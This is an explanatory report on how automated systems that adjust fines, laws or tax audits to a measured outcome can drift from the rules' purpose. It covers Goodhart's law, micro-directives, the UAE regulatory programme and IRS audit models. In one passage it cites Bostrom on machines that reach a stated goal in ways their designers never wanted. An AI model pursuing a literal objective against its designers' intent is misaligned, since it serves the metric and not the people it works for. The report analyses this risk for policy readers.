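# Legal penalties tuned to a measured outcome: how automated systems can drift from the purpose of the rules they enforce

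## What it means to tune a penalty to a measured outcome

A legislature usually sets a penalty by statute and changes it only by amending the statute. Some penalties change more often because an authority, or software acting for it, sets or revises them according to a measured outcome, such as the number of violations, hospital readmissions or repeat offences. The subject is partly about the economics of punishment and partly about an older worry over what happens to a statistic once people start to act on it.

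A city might fine drivers for speeding and revise the fine every three months according to the number of violations its cameras record. The purpose of the rule is whatever the city council wanted from it, presumably fewer deaths and injuries, and fines that residents can regard as fair. The measured outcome is the number of violations, which the city uses to judge whether its fine works. This number is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the danger the city cares about. An adjustment rule uses the count to set the next fine, for instance by raising the fine whenever the count has gone up. Some drivers then slow down, some learn where the cameras are, and a few take another road. The police and the camera operators may change their habits too. All this behaviour affects the next count, which is used to adjust the fine again, creating a feedback loop in which the city's past decisions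 shape the data behind its later ones. After enough rounds, the fine may be far from anything the council intended, and in this report "drift" means that growing gap.

Governments tuned penalties by hand long before they had software to do it. In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year that decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days the first time, sixty the second, and indefinitely the third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint the lenient ones. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 a year earlier. Deaths for the year fell to 284, and the governor claimed that forty lives had been saved. Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, checked his claim against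 nine years of records. The case has nearly every feature of the imagined city, except that the adjustment rule was one politician's judgement.

### Three degrees of automation

These arrangements differ in how much of the work a machine does, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the lawmaker still decides in advance.

The lawmaker decides nearly everything in an automatic ladder. The rules list a fixed series of rising penalties, and software applies the next one each time it records a failure. The city's computer would count a driver's tickets and look up the amount. Australia has penalized benefit claimants this way.

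With a formula penalty, the lawmaker publishes a formula, and the authority uses it to recalculate the penalty from measured results at set intervals. The United States cuts payments to hospitals with high readmissions this way. No one votes on each new amount, but anyone with the data can calculate and dispute it.

A learning regulator goes further, because its designers choose only the outcome to measure and the limits within which the software may adjust penalties or taxes. The software tries a schedule, observes what follows, and shifts towards schedules that improved the outcome. In the city, it might charge different fines in different districts and keep whichever preceded the lowest count. The choice of outcome therefore determines almost everything about the penalties. Automatic ladders and formula penalties are in force and have track records, but the learning regulators that researchers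 have studied set taxes and punishments for simulated populations, and giving such systems real legal powers remains a proposal.

### What a fine is supposed to do

Any of these arrangements needs some theory of why moving a penalty should move behaviour. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person offends, he assumed, if the expected utility of doing so is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the value of an uncertain prospect, with each possible result weighted by its probability. If *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* the fine, *Y* the income from the offence (in money or satisfaction) and *U* the person's utility function, then

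EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either *p* or *f* lowers this sum and so discourages the offence. Someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average result, commits the act if and only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, *p* × *f* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*).

The right size of the fine follows in two steps. Let *h* be the harm that the act does to other people. If the authority sets the fine so that *p* × *f* = *h*, people will commit the act only when they gain more from it than others lose, which is the result economists call efficient. Dividing both sides by *p* gives

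f = h / p,

so that if cameras catch one speeder in ten, the fine should be ten times the harm. On average, offenders then bear the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker worked out the case in which conviction is certain, where the fine equals the harm done by one more offence, plus the cost of catching and convicting the offender if that cost is not negligible.

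The formula and the city's adjustment rule can have different goals. Becker wanted to minimise total social loss, which is the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of police and courts, and the cost of punishment. He specified that this is the same as minimising offences only if enforcement and punishment cost nothing and every offence does more harm than it brings gain. Otherwise, the best number of offences is above zero, and a city that drives its count towards zero is pursuing a different goal.

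A second mismatch is that the fine *h*/*p* does not depend on how strongly drivers react to it, while a rule that raises the fine for as long as the count stays high depends on almost nothing else. If drivers react weakly, their fines keep rising even though the harm they do has not changed. The two methods also diverge if the city installs more cameras. The chance of being caught goes up, so the formula gives a lower fine. The number of recorded violations probably goes up too, in which case the adjustment rule gives a higher one.

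Drivers may react only weakly to the size of a fine. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records with the driving histories of more than a million cars. After a driver received a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and re-offending by 70 per cent, but a higher fine added only a little. These drivers responded mostly to being punished at all. People with experience of the courts had long suspected something similar, and Becker reported their view that the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation, which follows from his model, is that offenders like risk; Dušek and Traxler's is that drivers learn from the ticket. A city that can adjust only the size of the fine, and not the probability of punishment, may be limited to the less effective option.

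The model also implies that if the state can choose both *p* and *f*, and people are indifferent to risk, the cheapest way to reach any level of deterrence is to catch very few offenders and take everything they own. Few people would want to see this automated. Polinsky and Shavell derive the result but note that many scholars find it unrealistic. They show that the best fine is generally lower when people dislike risk, because even a small chance of a ruinous fine is a burden on those exposed to it. Still, a regulator that learns to reduce both recorded offences and camera costs could be pushed towards rare, ruinous fines unless somebody had set a limit.

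Deterrence is only one purpose of punishment. On the view that penalties are a matter of desert, an offender should suffer what the wrong deserves, whatever the effect on anyone's later conduct, and graver wrongs should draw heavier penalties. Rehabilitation aims to change the offender, and incapacitation aims to physically prevent the offence, as prison does for a burglar. Becker believed that his framework could include vengeance, deterrence, compensation and rehabilitation as special cases, each holding under particular assumptions. He translated "the punishment fit the crime" into near-certain conviction and a penalty equal to the harm, and then objected that such a policy ignores the social cost of enforcement and punishment. Somebody who thinks that penalties must be deserved will not accept that cost as a reason to punish a person more, or less, than the wrong warrants. In Becker's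 account the best fine also depends on the harm and not on the offender's income, while Bentham wanted fines set as a share of the offender's fortune. A count of speeding violations does not measure what an offender deserves or can bear, so a system that sets penalties by the count alone will settle these questions without anyone having considered them.

Connecticut's crackdown on speeding neglected some aims of punishment, but the courts seem to have still considered them. Fewer speeding cases reached court after the crackdown, but a larger share ended in a verdict of not guilty. The change was only borderline statistically significant, and more vigorous defences may explain part of it, but Campbell and Ross thought that the courts, and probably the police, were reluctant to apply a penalty that seemed out of proportion. Suspending licences also failed to keep some people off the road, because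 they needed a car to get to work. Before the crackdown, almost no suspensions were for driving on an already suspended licence; afterwards, about 4 to 6 per cent were, perhaps in part because the police were looking harder. The judges' leniency weakened the governor's policy, but it also acted as a crude check on disproportionate penalties. A system that sends fines straight from the camera to the driver has no such check unless its designers build one in.

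### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about basing policy on a statistical measure comes from central banking. In *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart (1997) recalled that around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship in Britain between the demand for money and variables such as interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship was stable, it could control the money supply by changing interest rates. The controls were lifted in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its discovery.

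Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of it down to the change of regime itself. Banks freed from the old controls competed so fiercely for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. He also noticed that equations of this kind became unreliable in most developed countries during those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. He turned this observation into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase: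 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had studied the Connecticut crackdown, formulated Campbell's law while writing about the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. When superiors press for a high rate, officers can raise it by not recording complaints they do not expect to solve.

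In rough terms, Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes Goodhart's law, in which an inference fails because the rules have changed, from Campbell's law, in which people exploit a metric. In Goodhart's example, the banks openly did what the new rules allowed, and the statistic still failed. This suggests that catching cheats would not be enough to keep a tuned penalty serving its purpose.

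### Four ways for the measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures by mechanism into four variants, which often occur together. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its true goal *G* and acts instead on a metric *M*, for instance by permitting only states of the world in which *M* is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when acting on *M* destroys the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*.

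The regressional variant requires only noise. If *M* equals *G* plus a random error, cases with a very high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and a positive error, so the goal is met less well than the metric suggests. Only a perfect metric avoids this. A city that keeps whichever fine preceded its lowest quarterly count of violations is choosing that fine partly because of conditions unrelated to it, such as bad weather and light traffic.

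A similar effect made the Connecticut figures hard to interpret. The state began its crackdown because 1955 had been an exceptionally bad year, and exceptional years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway. Campbell and Ross pointed out that some fall from 324 deaths was to be expected for that reason alone, and that the rise from 1954 to 1955 had been more than twice as large as the drop that followed. But their later data showed Connecticut's death rate falling faster than that of four neighbouring states through 1959, which a return to normal does not plausibly explain. They concluded that the downward trend was real but its cause remained unproved. Software would face the same problem every quarter. If it raises the penalty after bad periods, improvement will usually follow, and a system that learns from its own record without allowing for this will count the improvement as an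 effect of the higher penalty, whether or not it was.

Extremal failure comes from pushing the metric outside its observed range. The relationship may have been a simplification that was good enough in the middle of that range, or a different process may take over beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reads once the wind exceeds its design limit. For the speeding fine, violations may fall steadily as the fine rises from small to moderate, then stop falling once the fine is more than drivers can pay.

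In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. This can happen even when the regulator understands the system perfectly well. For example, someone who builds enough windmills based on a wind-speed map will alter the wind. In the bluntest form, the regulator changes the metric directly, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching the pupils anything more. A city can do the same by raising the speed at which its cameras trigger, which reduces recorded violations without making anyone drive slower.

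The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. Sometimes they anticipate what the regulator will select for and act to benefit from it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this case the closest to Campbell's law. In other cases the regulator creates the problem with an incentive. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. In their notation, the agent's new goal is the old goal plus the regulator's metric, and the agent will improve the metric in whatever way is easiest. A speeding fine gives drivers a reason to avoid being recorded speeding, and they can do that just as well by braking for the camera and accelerating afterwards as by driving slowly throughout. Braking only for the camera is gaming in the strict sense, because it improves the measured outcome without serving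 the purpose of the rule.

The remedies differ with the mechanism. More months of data will help with noise but not with drivers who brake for cameras. All four variants depend on there being a single goal *G* for the metric to miss, and Manheim doubts that there always is one. A committee whose members want incompatible things may have no coherent goal, and its choice of metric may only hide the conflict. Councils and parliaments are such committees. If some members voted for the speeding fine to save lives, others to punish recklessness and a few to fill a hole in the budget, no count of violations can represent what they jointly wanted, and using software to optimise the count will in effect favour some of these aims over others.

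## Proposals and programmes for laws that adjust themselves

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, law professors at Chicago and Toronto, predicted that lawmakers would enact their goals and leave machines to translate them into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They called these commands micro-directives. Lawmakers would have to write a law's purpose into it, whereas a council can now fine speeders without agreeing on why. Casey and Niblett later compared a contract written in the same way to a self-driving car, whose passenger relies on the car to pick the speed and the lane, and they have also written about "self-driving laws".

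### From a goal to a command

Lawmakers have traditionally chosen between rules and standards. A rule, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes in advance what the law requires. It is easy to follow but crude, since it treats an empty road at noon like a wet one at night. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", fits the circumstances better, but drivers may not learn what it required until a judge decides their case. *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) cites Montana's standard, which until 1998 let drivers on certain highways go as fast as was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes and the state of the road.

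With a micro-directive, the law contains only a general objective, as a standard does. An algorithm uses data to work out what that objective requires of a particular person at a particular moment, and sends that person a specific instruction in time to follow it. Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, regard smart traffic lights as an early form. The complete instructions for a junction would list many conditions about traffic, weather, time of day and nearby vehicles, which no driver could read at the wheel. The light reduces them to red or green. Casey and Niblett treat the full micro-directive as an idealised extreme that brings out problems common to all such projects. Niblett discloses a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of a start-up that applies machine learning to law.

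A micro-directive tells people what to do but doesn't set the penalty for disobeying. When the speed limit shown on a dashboard drops from 60 to 50, a driver doing 55 becomes liable to a fine without changing speed. A system that adjusts directives according to a measured outcome therefore also changes who can be fined, even if the fine itself stays the same.

### The speed limit of zero

Casey and Niblett's main example is a personalised speed limit, which software would calculate for each driver and show on the dashboard. If lawmakers instruct the software only to minimise accidents, it will set the limit at zero, because stationary cars do not cause crashes. But the lawmakers also want people to get to work. To get a sensible limit, they must list everything they care about, including travel time, pollution and fuel, and give each a numerical weight.

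A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the weights. Let the accident cost of a kilometre rise with the square of the speed *v*, and let the cost of the time it takes fall as 1/*v*. If the council gives these two costs the weights *a* and *b*, the software looks for the speed that minimises

a × v² + b / v,

and finds it at

v = (b / 2a)^(1/3).

If the council gives no weight to travel time (*b* = 0), the best speed is zero. If the best speed under the council's first weights is 100 kilometres an hour, doubling the weight on accidents lowers the limit to about 79, even though the road and the drivers haven't changed. The council can use data to estimate how speed affects accidents, but not to determine *a* and *b*.

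Conventional lawmakers make the same judgement when they choose a speed limit of 55, but they can leave it unstated and may not even have a particular goal in mind. Casey and Niblett argue that lawmakers lose this option with software, because programmers must fix the objective precisely before the system starts. They warn that an inaccurate or imprecise objective can produce "perverse outcomes", and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses machines that achieve a stated goal in ways their designers never wanted. Drivers would notice a speed limit of zero on the first day, but a weight that was wrong by a third might misdirect them for years while the system's own reports showed it succeeding.

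The difficulty is worse for penalties, because lawmakers disagree about what punishment is for. Casey and Niblett contrast sentencing with bail, where judges have the fairly clear task of weighing the burden of detention against the risk that a defendant will flee or offend. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that machine learning could predict those risks well enough to reduce both detention and crime. Sentencing has no agreed objective, and a system built for retribution would need different data from one built for deterrence and would reach different sentences. Casey and Niblett expect this lack of agreement to be the biggest obstacle to their idea, and they accept that conventional lawmaking may survive where the disagreement persists. They add that one might doubt the legitimacy of a law whose purpose nobody can identify.

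Casey and Niblett suggest getting round the problem by training the software to predict what judges would have decided. The lawmaker then needs to agree only that past decisions were generally satisfactory. But this can change the penalty in ways that are easy to miss. They imagine a case in which 60 per cent of judges would hold the defendant liable. If the damages are 10,000 dollars, a defendant assigned a judge at random would pay 6,000 on average. Software that follows the majority raises this to 10,000. Software that awards 60 per cent of the damages every time keeps the average at 6,000 but makes people pay for being probably liable, which would be a drastic change in legal doctrine. The method also copies any bias that most judges share, and once software has replaced the judges, there will be few or no new decisions for it to learn from.

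### Fines fitted to the offender

Software that can fit a speed limit to a driver can also fit the fine. Casey and Niblett suggest this in a footnote and mention deterrence and social equality as possible grounds. The two can lead to very different fines. Under the deterrence formula *f* = *h*/*p*, if each offence does 50 dollars of harm, a commuter whom cameras catch half the time should pay 100 dollars, and a driver on quiet roads whom they catch one time in twenty should pay 1,000. Equality might call for fines in proportion to income, so that the penalty hurts rich and poor drivers about equally. A learning regulator designed only to reduce its count of violations would follow neither principle. It would raise the fine most for the drivers who responded most strongly, and these might be the poorest.

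Personalised pricing has a bad reputation in commerce, where a seller who knows a customer well can charge the most that customer will pay. Casey and Niblett think the danger may be smaller when a lawmaker sets the price, but they concede that this "certainly will not always be true".

Two other legal scholars, Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, have proposed personalizing negligence law and the mandatory rules of contract law to make them more accurate. In negligence cases, courts are supposed to ask how a reasonable person would have acted in the same situation, but Ben-Shahar and Porat point out that in practice courts consider far fewer of the person's circumstances than the theory requires. Mandatory contract rules also treat consumers with different needs the same way.

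Casey and Niblett point out that once the contract proposal puts every consumer of a given type under the same rule, nobody can observe how such consumers would behave without it. The bail study avoided a similar problem only because some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could see what happened when people whom a stricter judge would have detained were released. An algorithm that treats like cases alike removes this variation, and Casey and Niblett suggest that designers may have to restore some of it through randomisation. For a fine, this would mean charging similar drivers different amounts at random, which is sound experimental practice but would be hard for a city to justify to the drivers who were charged more.

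People also have an obvious reason to make themselves look like someone who pays less. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz considered such strategic behaviour in earlier work, but that work was about default rules, which people can contract out of. They acknowledged that the problem would be "substantially magnified" if most terms were not negotiable, and fines are not negotiable at all.

### Bob and his liver

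Barry, a law professor, and Hatfield and Kominers, who teach at business schools, base their main objection to personalized law on this behaviour. They ask the reader to imagine a technology that measures everyone's health perfectly, instantly and at no cost, so that the sickest patients can always be treated first. Bob, who has a bad liver, realises that he can move up the transplant queue by drinking a bottle of champagne. He will do so if an earlier transplant is worth more to him than the damage to his liver. Everyone he overtakes is then worse off, and the health service has a sicker patient to treat. Under a cruder system, such as first come, first served, Bob would have had no reason to drink the champagne.

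Better data would not help, because the example already assumes perfect data. The machine is right that Bob's liver has got worse. The mistake is to assume that the facts about Bob would stay the same once his treatment depended on them. This is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but Bob manipulates the facts that decide how the system treats him, while a speeder who brakes for the camera manipulates the count by which the city judges its fine. A personalized penalty that is also tuned to a measured outcome can be manipulated in both ways.

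Barry and colleagues divide the problem into three parts. Elicitation covers people who give the regulator incomplete or false information, as a driver might by understating her income to get a smaller fine. Signalling covers behaviour meant to disguise what a person is like. For example, customers could appear price-sensitive to Uber's software by checking the fare on their usual routes and then not ordering a ride. Moral hazard arises when the law encourages people to do harmful things, as with Bob's drinking. If a city allowed higher speeds to drivers whose cars protected them well, some might buy heavier cars, which are more dangerous to anyone they hit.

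A personalized law works as designed only if nobody under it gains by changing their behaviour, a condition that economists call incentive compatibility. For fines it takes a simple form. Let *F*(*t*) be the yearly amount that a driver of type *t* expects to pay, and let *c*(*t*, *s*) be what it costs that driver each year to pass as type *s*. Nobody has a reason to pretend if, for every pair of types,

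F(t) − F(s) ≤ c(t, s).

The fines for two types of driver can therefore differ by no more than the cost of switching from one type to the other. If a driver can look poor on paper for 50 dollars a year, a 300-dollar gap between the fines for rich and poor drivers will not last. Barry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to make personalized law meet this condition in general.

They take up two counterarguments. One is that false signals are too burdensome to be worth sending, which means that *c* is large in the formula. This is plausible for age or a twenty-year driving record, for example, but people may still send false signals if the reward is high enough, as Bob's case shows. The other is that personalized law will be too opaque for anyone to manipulate. Experience in commerce gives some reason to doubt this. Shoppers cannot inspect the software that sets prices at Amazon and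 other retailers, yet according to Barry and colleagues, customers' responses have made it harder for companies to tell who is really sensitive to price. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the openness that citizens expect of a democratic government.

Regulators could try to respond, but Barry and colleagues expect them to have too little information, legal authority and political will. Privacy law may keep them from collecting the facts they need, and people will muddle the data on purpose. Many regulators will probably personalize the law less than the technology allows because they are unsure how the public will react. Barry and colleagues still think personalized law may be a major step forward, but they disagree with people who expect a utopia. Their case rests on thought experiments and the behaviour of customers. People facing a penalty usually have more at stake than customers,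 so they will probably try harder.

### Personal commands and the rule of law

Even a system that nobody could manipulate would raise an objection of principle. *AI and Microdirectives*, an essay published by Schneier on Security, explains that the commands are "micro" because they are not impersonal general rules. But generality is much of what people mean by the rule of law. Everyone can read a general rule, argue about it in public and see whether the authorities apply it to their own friends. If two drivers side by side have different speed limits on their dashboards, each knows what to do for the next minute, but neither can tell from any published text whether either limit is correct.

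Casey and Niblett believe micro-directives could strengthen the rule of law. Under a vague standard, officials decide what the law meant after a person has acted, and they can use this freedom against people they dislike. A government that commits itself to an algorithm beforehand gives up that power. They regard the human brain as "even more of a black box" than machine learning, since judges' written reasons may only justify decisions reached on other grounds. Casey and Niblett want governments to disclose an algorithm's objective, programming choices, data selection and audit results.

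The argument from commitment has some force, but Casey and Niblett use it to recommend as little human intervention as possible wherever commitment or freedom from bias is important. Advance commitment protects citizens from officials who abuse their discretion, but it also prevents officials from acting when they notice that the objective is wrong. In Connecticut in 1956, for example, judges, and probably police, seem to have held back from applying a licence suspension that they found excessive. An algorithm built to prevent interference would have suspended the licences anyway.

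### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

No country has adopted micro-directives as a general method of lawmaking, but the United Arab Emirates is building a system that shares some of their features. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the prime minister said the system would track "the daily impact of laws on our people and economy" and regularly suggest updates to legislation. The Cabinet expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

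The UAE government presented a white paper on the design at Davos in January 2026. The design centres on what the UAE Government (2026) calls a unified regulatory digital twin, a live digital copy of all the country's regulation. The twin would monitor changes, propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, and it would be linked to enforcement mechanisms and the courts. *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the system would monitor a new law's effects in real time against defined metrics. Policymakers could use the results to decide whether to issue "targeted guidance" or make "local adjustments" to existing legislation. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm, expects businesses to face faster rule changes and closer supervision.

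Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the Cabinet, gave the latest account of the system at Dubai Future Week in November 2026. According to Al Bayan's newspaper report *مريم الحمادي* (2026), she said that it would track the enforcement of laws and assess their impact in real time, and that the government aimed to make it available to federal and local bodies in 2027. It will also draw on public opinion, find gaps in the law and draft legislation to fill them. Al Hammadi wants the government to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life.

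On paper, people still make the decisions. Specialists will review the drafts, and the white paper reserves every critical point "from data to decision" for a human. In January Al Hammadi said that AI may inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* reports that a new federal decree-law also bars AI systems from exercising discretionary powers that belong to federal bodies. The programme is therefore more cautious than Casey and Niblett's proposal, in which the machine issues the command itself. Casey and Niblett also warn that a private supplier who knows the code, or sees the data early, could manipulate a system of this kind. That warning applies here too, because the government developed its white paper with the technology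 company Presight and the consultancy PwC.

Neither the government's announcements nor Pinsent Masons' account mentions penalties, but the programme might still come to affect them. A "local adjustment" could be a higher fine, proposed after recorded violations had risen. An official would have to approve it, but how well that protected people would depend on how long the official had to think. The government wants a much faster process, although the white paper also ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law". The choice of metric may matter more than the approval step. Changes in quality of life take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one law, while a system connected to enforcement and the courts could have new counts of violations every day. Officials who want to know in real time whether a law is working will be tempted to use those counts.

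## Choosing the outcome to measure

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer who can measure only one of a worker's tasks, and rewards it generously, may get more of that task and less of everything else. The same argument applies to fines tied to a count of violations, because avoiding a fine is worth as much as earning a bonus of the same size.

### One task counted, one not

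Suppose a haulage company operates in the city with the adjustable speeding fine. Its managers spend *x* hours a week keeping their drivers under the limit, which the cameras measure, and *y* hours checking brakes, which nobody outside the company measures. The company benefits from both tasks even without a fine, since crashes are expensive. Let its weekly gain be

(6 + s) × x + 6 × y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy,

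where *s* is the amount that an hour of speed control saves in fines. The squared terms make each further hour on a task costlier than the last. The *xy* term is there because the same managers do both jobs, so time spent on one makes the other harder to fit in.

The company does best when one more hour on either task would gain it nothing, which gives two equations:

6 + s = x + ½y and 6 = y + ½x.

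With no fine (*s* = 0), the managers spend four hours on each task. If *s* rises to 3, they spend eight hours on speed and two on brakes. At 6, they spend twelve hours on speed and none on brakes. The city's count improves each time the fine rises, and nobody has cheated, because the trucks really are going slower.

Each increase in the fine adds two hours of speed control for every hour of brake checks it displaces. This makes the roads safer only if an hour on brakes prevents less than twice as much harm as an hour on speed, which the cameras can't measure. If it prevents three times as much, total safety falls from 16 to 14 to 12 as the fine rises, while the count of violations keeps improving. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, the best incentive for the measurable one may be weak, or none at all.

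This depends on the tasks competing for effort. If managers who read the speed logs also notice brake warnings, the *xy* term changes sign and a higher fine increases both kinds of work. A council would need to know which case applies before raising the fine. The same question arises for enforcers, since a police department judged by how many tickets it writes has less time for work that doesn't produce tickets.

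### What the usual measures leave out

A count of recorded violations misses every offence that nobody recorded, and counts a driver slightly over the speed limit the same as one doing twice the limit. The compliance rate among people whom inspectors check depends on whom they choose to check. Inspectors who go where they expect trouble will find a low rate, and they can raise it by visiting better-run businesses. Only random checks show how the whole population behaves. The amount of money recovered doesn't measure deterrence, since a fine that deterred every violation would bring in nothing, and enforcers can also start to pursue the money for its own sake.

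Re-arrest is the usual measure of reoffending. It leaves out offences that the police never solve and includes arrests of people who did nothing wrong. These errors matter more because they affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. Leaving aside wrongful arrests, the re-arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. A system that tunes penalties to re-arrest would treat people in the first group as twice as likely to reoffend, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

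*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that members of racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where the police go looking for offenders. It also found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Restricting the measure to violent crimes therefore does not remove the problem, though designers of risk scores have relied on some criminologists' conclusion that arrests for violent offences could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits them.

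A partial correction is to estimate the missing offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, by dividing the number of arrests in each group by that group's arrest rate. If the police make 100 arrests for a type of offence and one in five such offences leads to an arrest, there were about 500 offences, 400 of them unobserved. The arrest rates come from national surveys on crime and drug use, so errors in the surveys carry over to the corrected figure, and a national rate may not fit one county. A change in how the police patrol would also change the rate.

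### Who gets audited

The best evidence on how much the choice of measure matters comes from research on American tax audits. The research looked at whom to audit, not what penalty to impose, but most people who face a tax penalty do so through an audit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models to help choose whom to audit since the 1970s.

The outcome a tax agency chooses to measure can change whom it audits. If one taxpayer has a 90 per cent chance of owing another 500 dollars and a second has a 30 per cent chance of owing another 20,000, an agency that ranks returns by the chance of an error audits the first. An agency that ranks them by expected dollars audits the second, because the expected amounts are 450 dollars for the first and 6,000 for the second.

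In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), a team from the Treasury, the IRS and universities, with many members at Stanford, compared the two approaches. They used about 72,000 IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random selection matters because ordinary audits provide no data on the returns that the agency passed over. The researchers trained some models to predict whether a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than 200 dollars, and others to predict the amount. They then used the models to rank returns left out of the training data and selected the top 0.644 per cent, which was the average audit rate in those years and equals about 1.1 million audits a year nationally.

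| How the model ranked returns | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits finding no substantial error | Cost of the audits | Who faced audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, older linear method | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | More people at higher incomes |
| Chance of an error, newer method (random forest) | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Lower-middle and middle incomes, with nobody in the top fifth |
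| Expected dollars (random forest) | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | Mostly higher incomes |
| Actual dollars, known in advance | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion | Mostly higher incomes |

The newer method was much better than the older one at finding people who had made an error, but it found half as much money. Black and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to predict on low-income returns, so a model rewarded for accuracy selects mostly those returns. An agency that upgraded its software but kept its old measure would have collected less tax and stopped auditing the rich, while its reports showed fewer wasted audits.

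Ranking by dollars more than tripled the revenue, but nearly a quarter of the audits found no substantial error. That would have put some 260,000 taxpayers a year through a needless audit, compared with about 39,000 under the newer method. Someone who thinks the state should above all leave honest people alone could reasonably prefer the measure that brings in less revenue.

The advantage of ranking by dollars also depends on whether the agency is limited by the number of audits or by its budget. The table compares the rankings at a fixed number of audits. Black and colleagues also compared them at a fixed budget of $125 million, about what they estimate the IRS spent each year. With that budget, audits chosen by expected dollars found $2.2 billion, while audits chosen by the chance of an error found $3.7 billion. Audits of the highest earners can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones,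 so ranking by expected dollars used up the budget after fewer audits.

Choosing the returns that yield the most per dollar of audit cost would have found far more, about $21 billion on paper, but almost entirely from people on low incomes. Those audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

### The kind of error that counts

The measure can also affect who is audited within a single income group. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the IRS does not record race. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS's main program for choosing which claimants to audit was designed to find wrongly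 claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax.

To see whether this explained the gap, Elzayn and colleagues simulated both objectives on random audits, with the same number of audits for each. When the model predicted wrongly claimed credits, it selected 2.84 per cent of Black claimants and 1.09 per cent of the others, close to the estimated real audit rates of 3.00 and 1.04 per cent. When it predicted total unpaid tax, the gap reversed, with rates of 0.45 and 1.71 per cent, and the average error found rose from about 6,000 to 10,000 dollars.

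Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and such mistakes greatly reduce credits. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from claimants who hid business income, most of whom were not Black. Neither objective includes race, and someone reading the program's specification would have little reason to expect a racial gap.

Whether the IRS ranks taxpayers by the chance of an error or by its dollar amount mattered a lot for income, but it does not explain the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues found that ranking by chance widened the gap under one objective and narrowed it under the other. The focus on credits explains only part of the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points, compared with the estimated 2.0. The rest may come partly from poor data. For instance, the birth records that the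 IRS uses to check claims lack the father's details more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim. Changing the objective would be expensive in the short run, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, while auditing any other claimant costs about $23.

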